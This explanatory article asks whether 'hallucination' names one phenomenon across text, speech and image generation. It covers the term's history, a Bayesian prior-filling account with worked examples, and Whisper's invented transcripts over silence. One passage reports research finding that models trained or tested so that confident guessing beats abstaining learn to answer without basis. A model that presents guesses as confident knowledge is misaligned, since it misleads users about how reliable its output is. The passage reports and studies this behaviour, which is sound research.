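# Does one concept of hallucination cover text, speech and image generation?

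## What do text, speech and image generators do, and what is called hallucination in each?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a part of a generative model's output that the input does not support or that the facts contradict. Examples are a false date in an answer, a sentence in a transcript that nobody spoke, and a bench in the description of a photograph that shows no bench. Generative models learn from large collections of text, recordings or pictures and then produce new material of the same kind. Researchers in several fields adopted the word "hallucination" at different times and with different meanings. In image processing, it first meant a result that people wanted.

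A common explanation for all of these cases is that the model has learned what outputs usually look like and fills in whatever the input leaves open with what it has learned to expect. Judging that explanation requires knowing roughly how the models produce their output and what the people who work on each kind of model have meant by "hallucination".

### Conditional generation

Nearly all the systems discussed here do conditional generation, which means they take an input x (a question, a recording, a blurred photograph) and produce an output y (an answer, a transcript, a sharp photograph). Most inputs allow more than one acceptable output, so the model learns a probability distribution, p(y | x), the probability of y given x. Training makes outputs more probable if they resemble those paired with similar inputs in the training data. To produce an output, the program either draws one at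 random according to these probabilities, called sampling, or searches for a highly probable one.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the output is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) made this point about programs that summarise documents. Most of these programs learn to give high probability, word by word, to summaries that people wrote, which does not necessarily reward agreement with the document. A summary can therefore be inconsistent with its document and still be fairly probable. A generator also has a probability distribution over outputs for every input, including a silent recording or a question about a person who never lived. Unless an empty transcript or "I don't know" is a probable output, the generator will produce something else.

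A text has far too many possible versions for a program to score them all, so language models work in small steps. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

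p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Choosing each token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, and sampling draws a token at random. With any of these methods, the model conditions each new token on the earlier ones, so an early mistake affects what follows. As the text grows, the model's own words make up more of what it conditions on. Many speech recognisers also work this way, as do some speech synthesisers and image generators, whose tokens stand for snippets of sound or patches of a picture.

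Many image generators use a different method, diffusion. In training, the developers add random noise to clean pictures, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to complete static, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure static and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each pass, until a clean picture remains. The network can also take a written prompt or a damaged photograph as an extra input at every pass, which steers the result. Without any such input, the program still produces a picture that looks typical of the training set. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so running the program several times on the same blurred photograph gives some idea of which details the photograph determines and which the model supplies.

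### Seven tasks

A language model answering from memory has no document to consult, so the information it needs must be in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami, rather than Jon Fosse, as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The same answer correctly describes Murakami as a novelist of alienation and surrealism, which makes the false part easier to believe.

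A summariser, by contrast, is given a document to shorten, so a reader can compare the summary with its source. A caption can likewise be compared with the image it describes. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, show a photograph of a woman on a cell phone, for which one model wrote that she was sitting on a bench, although there was no bench. They checked captions against lists of the objects in each photograph, covering 80 common kinds, and found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on a standard test set mentioned an absent object, depending on the model. A widely used automatic score, which compares a caption with captions that people wrote, rated the bench caption higher than a correct one from another model (0.87 against 0.54).

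A speech recogniser turns a recording into written words. All recognisers make ordinary errors, such as writing "fifteen" for "fifty". People call it hallucination when the transcript contains fluent words with no counterpart in the sound, such as a whole sentence over a stretch of silence. A speech synthesiser turns written text into a voice that reads it aloud. The text fixes the words but leaves open the pace, the melody and often the voice itself, so the model has to supply them. Listeners accept this, but they object when the voice adds, drops or repeats words.

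Restoration means recovering a clear image from a blurred, noisy, small or incomplete one. It includes super-resolution, which enlarges a small picture and adds detail, and inpainting, which fills a missing area. Usually many different sharp images would have produced the same damaged one, and the program has to choose one of them. Finally, a program that makes an image from a prompt may have to produce a million pixels from a dozen words. It invents almost everything in the picture, as the user asked it to, so the picture can be wrong only about what the prompt specified. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of pears for a prompt about peaches, and a triangular clock for a prompt that asked for an oval one.

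### How the word changed its meaning

An early use in computing comes from a doctoral thesis on fingerprints. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, wanted a neural network that would clean up noisy prints, in which sweat pores and smudges look like real features of the ridges. He planned the work in two stages. The network should first produce clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input, so that it had the right "vocabulary" of outputs, and only afterwards should he adapt it so that a real print produced a clean pattern close to that print. He called the first stage hallucination. It was a step in the design, and he wanted it to succeed. (The second stage worked for one-dimensional slices of prints but not satisfactorily for whole images.)

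The use that caught on came from Baker and Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (2000). Faces in surveillance footage are often tiny, and enlarging them is a problem with more unknowns than equations, because each pixel of the small image is roughly the average of a block of pixels in the large one. Baker and Kanade supplied the missing constraints from 596 frontal photographs of faces. For each point in the new image, their algorithm found the training face that most resembled the input around that point at low resolution, and copied its local pattern of light and dark. It then solved for the large image that best fitted both the small original and the copied patterns. A face of 12 by 16 pixels became one of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels. Given three slightly shifted copies of a face that small, the algorithm drew clear eyes despite "almost no evidence for them in the input".

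Their summary calls the additional pixels "in effect, hallucinated", a phrase already used in the technical report of the same title (Baker and Kanade, 1999). They meant no criticism by it. On faces, the method clearly beat a standard smoothing technique. On miscellaneous photographs, mostly of outdoor scenes, it did worse than that technique, as expected, since the program had learned only faces. Baker and Kanade also stated that the enlargement adds no new information. They listed as a benefit that someone who saw the enlarged face would be much more confident about whether they had met the person. That reads less comfortably today, because the viewer becomes more confident without gaining any information.

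Around 2018, "hallucination" came to name a fault. The captioning work with the invented bench dates from that year, as does *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which used the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". It found that many common designs of translation system would produce such output, and that a simple search could find examples. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) later separated two prominent kinds: detached output, which reads well but is unrelated to the original, and oscillatory output, which gets stuck repeating a phrase. In machine translation, the term was thus used for severe failures and did not cover a mistranslated word.

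Summarisation researchers set a lower threshold, counting even a single unsupported phrase in an otherwise good summary as hallucination. *AI Hallucinations: A Misnomer Worth Clarifying* (2024) collects definitions from 2019 and 2020 that show the term was already used loosely: text that is "fluent but unfaithful to the source", translations that contain more information than a reference translation, and fluent text that distracts the reader from wrong facts. The first definition compares the output with the input, the second with another person's translation, and the third with the world, so an output can pass one test and fail another.

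With chatbots, the last of these three senses became the common one in everyday speech. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, it warned of hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true", and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense. Liu and colleagues link this widening to the models' growing ability. People began to ask them questions without supplying a document, so there was no source text to which the answers could be faithful or unfaithful.

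The older, neutral sense of "hallucination" never quite disappeared. Maynez and colleagues write that continuing an open-ended text "requires the model to hallucinate text". Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, called language models "dream machines", according to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*. In his view, the model always does the same thing, and people say "hallucination" when the result is wrong. In image research, Chen and colleagues describe how the word once stood for useful invention but now often concerns whether a generated picture matches its prompt.

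### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

The most widely used vocabulary comes from work on text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and distinguishes two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the survey's example, the summary of an article about the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine adds that China has already started clinical trials, though the article does not mention China.

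The added statement may well be true, so a second pair of terms is needed. Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the source or prompt, and factuality means that it agrees with the world, whatever the source says. A summary that repeats a wrong date from its article is faithful but not factual. As an example of the reverse, Maynez and colleagues cite a news report about the London mayoral election that never gives the year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct. The journalist's own summary also added the year, so on a strict reading it contains a hallucination too.

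Researchers disagree about whether such additions are faults. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they are true and make the summary better, while Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat them with caution because a reader cannot verify them from the source. True additions were rare, at least at the time. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, generated by four systems that were small by present standards. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

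The boundaries between these terms are not always clear. Maynez and colleagues count any misuse of material from the document as intrinsic, such as a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article only names him as a candidate. Under the later wording of Ji and colleagues, the same phrase would arguably be extrinsic, because the article does not say that he had never held the office. Chen and colleagues apply faithfulness and factuality to images, where the distinction is also unclear. When a model drew an abdominal X-ray instead of the expected chest X-ray, they classed the error as one of factuality, although it could equally be called a failure to follow the request.

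Even within text, hallucinations may not all be the same kind of error. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes the hallucinations of translation systems as unlike those in summarisation and question answering. They are much rarer and hard to find in clean data, possibly because a translation system has less freedom in what to write. Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination can also depend on the task. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on factual questions would call it correct. These differences, along with the invented eyes in an enlarged face and the sentence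 that a speech recogniser produces from silence, raise the question of whether "hallucination" refers to one phenomenon or several.

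## What exactly does the prior-filling account claim?

The idea that a model fills in whatever its input leaves open has a precise form in Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how evidence should change probabilities. With y for an output and x for the evidence, the rule is

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One multiplies the two factors for every possible output, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1. The prior, p(y), is the probability of output y before the model processes the particular input. The likelihood, p(x | y), is the probability of the evidence x if y were the right output. The resulting posterior, p(y | x), is the distribution from which a generator takes its output.

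Evidence means anything that bears on the right output in a particular case, such as the recording, the damaged photograph, the source document or the prompt. When a language model answers from memory, evidence also includes the facts stored in its weights. This complicates the account, because the same weights hold the prior and there is no simple way to tell the two apart.

Now suppose the evidence is equally probable under every output, so that p(x | y) is some constant c. Then

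p(y | x) = c · p(y) / (sum of c · p(y′) over all outputs y′) = p(y)

According to the prior-filling account, hallucinations arise when the evidence does not settle the content and the prior supplies it. In Bayes' rule, if the likelihood is the same for every candidate output, it cancels and the posterior equals the prior.

### A worked example

A hypothetical speech recogniser has only three possible transcripts. Many of its training recordings were online videos, so its prior is 0.70 for "thank you for watching", 0.25 for "take two tablets" and 0.05 for an empty transcript. The table gives the posterior for three recordings.

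| Transcript | Prior | Clear speech | Uninformative noise | Near silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 5% | 0.002% | 5% | 34% |
| "thank you for watching" | 70% | 0.3% | 70% | 48% |
| "take two tablets" | 25% | 99.7% | 25% | 17% |

In the clear recording, someone says "take two tablets". The likelihoods, in the order of the table, are 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.9. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.000005, 0.0007 and 0.225, so the spoken phrase gets 99.7% of the total. The prior favoured the second phrase in the table over the spoken one by almost three to one, but a bad prior does little harm when the evidence is good.

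The noisy recording is equally probable under all three transcripts, and the prior comes back unchanged.

The third recording is ten times as likely under the empty transcript as under either alternative (likelihoods of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05), but "thank you for watching" still leads by 48% to 34% because the prior favoured that phrase over the empty transcript fourteen to one. The prior can therefore decide the output even when the evidence points the other way, provided the evidence is weak enough.

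Whether noise is uninformative depends on the training data. If the developers had paired thousands of noisy recordings with empty transcripts, noise would be much more probable under the empty transcript than under the other two, and the recogniser would have learned to write nothing when given noise.

### Do real networks behave like this?

The prior-filling account makes the empirical claim that a trained network's output moves towards the prior as the evidence weakens. Bayes' rule is a theorem, so it cannot count as support for this claim. Most modern generators compute p(y | x) directly rather than storing a prior and a likelihood and multiplying them.

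Training gives a reason to expect this for inputs that resemble the training data. It penalises a model for giving low probability to the right output. If a kind of input carries no information about the right output, the penalty is lowest when the model gives each output a probability equal to its frequency with such inputs in training.

Theory gives much weaker guarantees for inputs unlike the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) used eight datasets to test networks that label images or texts or estimate a number from them. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often moved towards the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a labelling task, that prediction is the frequencies of the labels in training. The signal from an unfamiliar input tended to shrink as it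 passed through the layers, so the network's fixed constants determined the result. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. The experiments did not include generators that write whole sentences or draw pictures, so they make the account plausible for those generators but do not confirm it.

A more recent argument concerns models that answer questions about images. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that next-word probabilities approach the language prior when the image no longer distinguishes between the candidate words. The proof assumes that loss of distinction, so it is a more general version of the cancellation above. Experiments are still needed to determine when and why a network stops using an informative image.

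### A correct inference and a bad report

In the noisy case, the recogniser made no mistake in its inference. If its prior matches the recordings that people give it, "thank you for watching" is right in 70% of such cases. The problem is that the program prints the phrase without showing the 30% chance that it is wrong. The reader sees the same plain text as for the clear recording, where the phrase had a 99.7% chance of being right.

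*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) similarly describes AI hallucinations as a predictable result of inference under uncertainty. It adds that a system could check its hypotheses before output, so they "need not be emitted uncritically".

How a model reports uncertainty depends partly on what its training rewards. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave a language model further training on multiple-choice questions, scoring right answers 2 and wrong answers −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed at random as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. Both results follow from the average score for a blind guess among four options, 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. According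 to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that, in general, if tests reward a confident guess over an honest abstention, the best policy is to answer even without any basis.

A further experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that the model had the information it needed to abstain. They trained one copy to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another to give that answer equally often but regardless of familiarity. On new questions, only the first copy abstained more as the questions became less familiar. A third copy, trained on the correct answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as familiarity fell.

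A better reporting rule only partly solves the problem, though. Suppose the invented recogniser could mark a passage as unclear without penalty, with the other rewards unchanged. It should then print a transcript only if the transcript's probability exceeds 60%, where the expected gain and loss balance. Under that rule, it would no longer print "thank you for watching" near silence, where the probability is 48%, but would still print it over noise, where the probability is 70%.

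### Gap, conflict and misfit

People often say "the prior took over" about three different situations. One is a gap, where the evidence is weak or absent, so the prior determines the output. In its strict form, the prior-filling account covers only gaps, such as the noisy and near-silent recordings.

In a conflict, good evidence is available and the prior overrides it. A model can get there by giving the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does, which one can write as

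p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y)^w · p(y)

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the model ignores the evidence. If w is 0.1, the invented recogniser fails even on the clear recording. It gives "thank you for watching" a probability of 57% and "take two tablets" 40%, though anyone listening can hear that the speaker says "take two tablets". Here the inference itself is wrong, so a more candid report of it would still give the wrong probabilities.

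Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for conflicts in text. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. In the simplest example, the model must say whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". It may answer Einstein because the theory and the name often occur together. Over 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the models had to choose between bare names. Many errors remained even when the model gave the deciding fact correctly in response to a separate question. The mathematical part of the work is less informative about causes because it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two candidates. That amounts to setting w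 to zero, which guarantees that the more frequent association prevails.

In a misfit, the learned prior is wrong and yields things that never occur in real data. If the recogniser gave a prior of 0.2 to "thank you for for watching", which no speaker said, it would output that phrase over noise one time in five. *Hallucinations both in and out of context*, which simulates how people might come to hear absent speech, separates this from a gap. The simulated listener inferred absent words that suited the conversation when its sensory evidence became less precise. It inferred words that did not suit the conversation only after the modellers also gave it abnormal expectations about word order.

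Some errors belong to none of these. A language model that repeats a popular misconception may have learned accurately from text that was itself wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes such consistent errors from arbitrary ones, which change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong variant on the next. The paper calls it "unhelpful" to combine such different mechanisms under one name.

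Telling a gap from a conflict is hard when the evidence is in the weights. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose taking a question that a model has answered wrongly and rewording it about ten times without adding hints. If any version brings out the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible and call the error a semantic illusion, which is close to a conflict. If every version brings out a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation, which is close to a gap. The test is easy to run and the labels are fairly stable, but a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge. The invented recogniser, sampling its transcript from pure noise, would write "take two tablets" a quarter of the time, so a few repetitions would probably produce it. This is a practical concern, because for the typical semantic illusion the two models tested were right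 on only 17% and 13% of the rewordings.

### The strong-priors theory of human hallucination

Researchers who study human perception have long used the same rule. According to *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a wide range of illusions are consistent with a perceiver who optimally combines the signal with prior expectations. The strong-priors theory extends this to hallucinations. On this theory, people hear or see things that are not there when their expectations outweigh sensory evidence.

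The best-known experiment is by Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They asked 59 people to detect a faint tone in noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. Early on, the tone usually accompanied the checkerboard, so participants learned to expect it. Later the tone was often absent or too quiet to hear. People in every group sometimes reported a tone that was not there, but those who heard voices in daily life did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. Powers and colleagues then fitted a model that estimated how much weight each person gave the prior relative to the sensory evidence, and the weight was higher in the voice-hearers. Since all the participants faced weak evidence, they explain the difference by some people giving their expectations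 too much weight, which is closer to conflict than to gap.

Later work supports part of this. *Hallucinations and Strong Priors* (Corlett, Horga and colleagues, 2018) reviews findings from independent laboratories that strong priors can produce hallucinations in healthy people. *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 studies with 1,391 participants and found that people with hallucinatory experiences are readier to report a voice in noise. The distinction between inference and report matters here too, because people may be readier to report a voice without being more likely to hear one. Powers and colleagues have some evidence that such reports can reflect perception, since brain regions that respond to tones were more active when participants reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported none.

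The theory is still in dispute. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* notes that direct comparisons with healthy people have not consistently found that patients rely too much on priors, and some have found that they rely too little. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, consider the theory underspecified, including in Horga's own earlier work. They simulated one common reading of it, in which people are slow to revise their expectations, and it failed to reproduce the behaviour of people who hallucinate. The simulation did reproduce that behaviour when they added an initial bias towards expecting a signal. According to a rival theory, hallucinations arise because people attach too much significance to irrelevant stimuli.

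Several writers apply the theory to machines. In *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, Barros (2025) applies Bayes' rule to the brain, compares this with next-word prediction, and proposes that hallucination may be inherent in advanced intelligence; the essay reports no experiment. The analogy shows that one equation can describe both cases. It gives no reason to think that machines overweight their priors, because Powers and colleagues estimated that weight from people's behaviour in a listening task. The analogy also fits a speech recogniser, which has an incoming signal to weigh against its prior, better than a language model answering from memory, which has no comparable signal. People who hallucinate also have an experience, which the equation does not require. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* likewise treats brains and language models as inference systems under uncertainty, but it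 does not treat them as psychologically equivalent and calls such parallels provisional.

### Measuring how far the evidence supports an output

To test the account, one needs to know how much of an output came from the evidence. A natural measure is the contrast between the model's probability for the output with the evidence and without it:

contrast(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Statisticians call this pointwise mutual information. With logarithms to base 2, a contrast of 1 means the evidence doubled the output's probability, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made the output less probable. For noise, all three invented transcripts have a contrast of 0. For near silence, the empty transcript has a contrast of 2.8 and "thank you for watching" has −0.5. The recogniser would print "thank you for watching" even though the recording had made it less probable.

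*Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) uses an early version of the idea, comparing a language model that has access to the source with one that doesn't. Suppose a source table gives a person's profession but not their nationality, and the text begins "is a french writer". The model with the source puts most of its probability on the profession, so it gives "french" a lower probability than the other model does. That difference marks the word as unsupported. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) later used a conditional form of the measure for summaries, and *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) used one to score how faithful a chatbot's reply is to a document.

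The contrast measures support rather than probability. A transcript whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has a contrast of about 10 but is still almost certainly wrong. "Thank you for watching" can never score above about 0.5, even for a perfect recording of someone saying it, because its prior probability is already 70%. Ranking outputs by contrast alone ignores the prior, which is sometimes the better guide. In practice, the prior usually comes from running the model with the input removed or blanked out, and different ways of blanking it may give different priors.

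### Four predictions

The account predicts that weaker evidence leads to more fabrication. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes*, similarly argue that rain, fog and darkness push models towards what their language training makes likely. Bad images also cause ordinary misreadings, so a rising error rate would not be enough to show this. The errors would have to move towards what the model produces without the image. There is a more specific sign in the 2022 summarisation study, which used the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. A model's probabilities were more spread out at the first word of a hallucinated passage than at words that were not hallucinated (entropy of 3.1 against 2.4 for one model, and 4.2 against 3.7 for another). If fabrications were just as common with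 excellent evidence as with poor, the strict account would be wrong, and conflict would be the more likely explanation.

Fabrications should also resemble common training data. The stock phrases that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper writes over silence are a likely example. But a model can fall back on what was common for a particular kind of input rather than what was common overall. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Given new unfamiliar questions, the model moved towards an even split between B and C. A misfit would instead produce things with no counterpart in the training data.

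If the evidence fails but the prior is intact, the output should remain fluent. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, show that losing contact with the sound does not always have this result. When they bypassed the last stage of the encoder, the part of a recogniser that converts sound into a form the rest can turn into text, one recogniser mostly produced garbled fragments and the other repeated itself. None of the 354 outputs they classified was a fluent fabrication, including those from tests in which they disabled another component or bypassed a middle stage. Such an internal fault differs from a poor recording because the remaining parts receive signals unlike any they met in training. The prediction therefore holds only where the damage to the evidence leaves the rest of the system working normally.

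Finally, strengthening the evidence's share should help. One can supply better evidence, such as a cleaner recording, or give the existing evidence more weight, as contrastive decoding does. More weight can help with a conflict but not with a gap. In the near-silent example, doubling the weight of the evidence (w = 2) raises the probability of the empty transcript from 34% to 84%. Over pure noise, there is no support to amplify, so only new evidence or abstention can help. Kim and colleagues found a similar division when they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were the hardest errors to correct even with external knowledge.

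## Does speech fit the account?

Transcription gives the cleanest test of the prior-filling account. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words the recogniser writes did not come from a speaker.

Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its encoder processes up to 30 seconds of sound at a time, and its decoder, in effect a language model, then writes the text. Whisper is still widely used. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of the large-v3 version, eight times as many as the nearest open rival. The Whisper figures below are for large-v3 unless the text names another version or OpenAI's online service.

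### Words over silence and noise

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 recordings of traffic, animals, machines, artificial noise and silence, after removing everything tagged as voice or music. Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these outputs, and the ten most common outputs made up more than half. Further down the list are "subtitles by the amara org community" and "hello everyone welcome to my channel".

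This is roughly what the account predicts. Some entries, such as "so", "the" and "oh", are common in English. The video phrases are rare in ordinary speech, but they would suit the end of an online video, when music plays and nobody talks. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, note that nobody checked Whisper's training transcripts by hand, so silence and music may have been paired with arbitrary text. In that case, Whisper learned which text usually accompanies silence, much as the fine-tuned model of Kang and colleagues learned that the answer to an unfamiliar question was B or C, and bad labels would be part of the cause. Neither study compares the phrases with the training data, so the only evidence linking them to video captions is their wording.

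A recording without speech can also contain other sounds that influence the text. "Meow" is among Whisper's more common outputs for such recordings, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports the output "dog, dog, dog, dog" for a barking dog. In these cases Whisper labelled the sound even though there was no speech to transcribe.

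Other studies report much higher rates. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of near-silent room noise, 89.9% of 1,168 everyday sounds and 97.0% of 600 pieces of music, a few of which may contain singing. With only 42 near-silent clips, a different result on one clip would change the first figure by 2.4 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers count and filter output. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate on Zolkepli's silent clips rises from 61.9% to 100%. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and by default it discards the text if that probability is above 0.6 and its average confidence in the words is low. Aparin and colleagues apply both conditions, so invented text is kept if Whisper's confidence in it is high. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala appear to discard text based on the no-speech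 probability alone, which would explain why their rate on the same collection of city sounds is 20 points lower.

| Study | Recordings | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 near-silent clips | words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | the same 42 clips | any output | 100% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 city sounds | text left after the no-speech filter | 76.1% |
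| Aparin and colleagues | 8,732 city sounds | clips that pass the two-part filter | 96.0% |

The choice of recordings makes an even larger difference. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for obvious failures and found them in 54.7% of clips from a set of noisy YouTube recordings, but in only 0.01% of clips from a set of carefully prepared read speech. Most speech collections keep only the parts of recordings where someone is talking, so they leave out the places where Whisper fails.

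### Speakers who pause

The earliest large study of real speakers is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). In spring 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. The researchers transcribed every segment twice, looked for passages that changed between the runs, and checked these by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the first run and a line about egg wash in the second.

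About 1.4% of transcriptions contained an invention of this kind. The true rate is probably higher, since the method misses inventions that came out the same both times. Of the inventions it found, 38% were harmful by the study's criteria, for example because they added violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website.

The inventions typically followed an accurate transcript of what the person had said, which fits the account that the decoder keeps producing text after the speech ends. Inventions were more common in segments from speakers with aphasia (1.7% against 1.2%), and non-speech, meaning silence or background noise, made up much more of those segments (41% against 15%). Within each group, though, the segments with inventions had only slightly more non-speech than the rest, at 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others. In a statistical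 model that combined these factors, an increase of ten percentage points in non-speech was associated with only about 10% higher odds of an invention.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by the same team that found a stronger link between non-speech and invented text. In its longer segments, transcribed in October 2023, each extra ten percentage points of non-speech was associated with about 24% higher odds of invention. Of the 56 inventions the team confirmed, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. Aphasia raised the odds considerably even after the team allowed for pauses and background noise. One possible reason is that the speech itself was harder to make out, which would also count as weak evidence of what was said.

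An experiment can separate the effect of pauses from the effect of everything else about a speaker. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the transcripts when they added one second of sound, and in 44.5% when they added 30 seconds. In a later test on similar material, they removed every stretch that a separate speech detector marked as containing no speech before transcribing the rest. The hallucination rate fell from 21.3% to 0.2%, and word errors fell from 104.8% of the words spoken to 8.0%. Word errors can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. The speech was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the stretches without speech cause the hallucinations.

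An empty stretch of audio is not enough by itself, however, to make a recogniser invent text. Mei and colleagues tested five rival services, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no inventions. OpenAI's own service also improved quickly. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments that had caused inventions in the spring still did. A recogniser can evidently leave such a gap blank, provided its developers have made an empty transcript probable or added a filter that works.

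### Clip length and search

If the absence of speech were all that mattered, the length of a silent or noisy clip should make no difference. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 non-speech sounds to set lengths, and the rate changed greatly:

| Length of clip | Clips with invented text | Share of inventions among the 30 most common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
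| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

They suspect that the rise for the longest recordings is related to Whisper's 30-second window, since Whisper applies extra rules to recordings that exceed it. This doesn't explain the high rate at one second. Nobody could have derived the pattern in the table from the account beforehand, though a defender of the account could reply that length is part of the input. Whisper pads short clips with silence to fill the window, and one second of rain followed by 29 seconds of silence may resemble different training examples from ten seconds of rain.

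The account explains what Whisper writes better than it explains whether Whisper writes anything. When the researchers changed the length of a sound and Whisper still invented text, the new text matched the text for the original clip in less than a third of cases. The particular sound therefore had limited influence on the words, many of which came from a small set.

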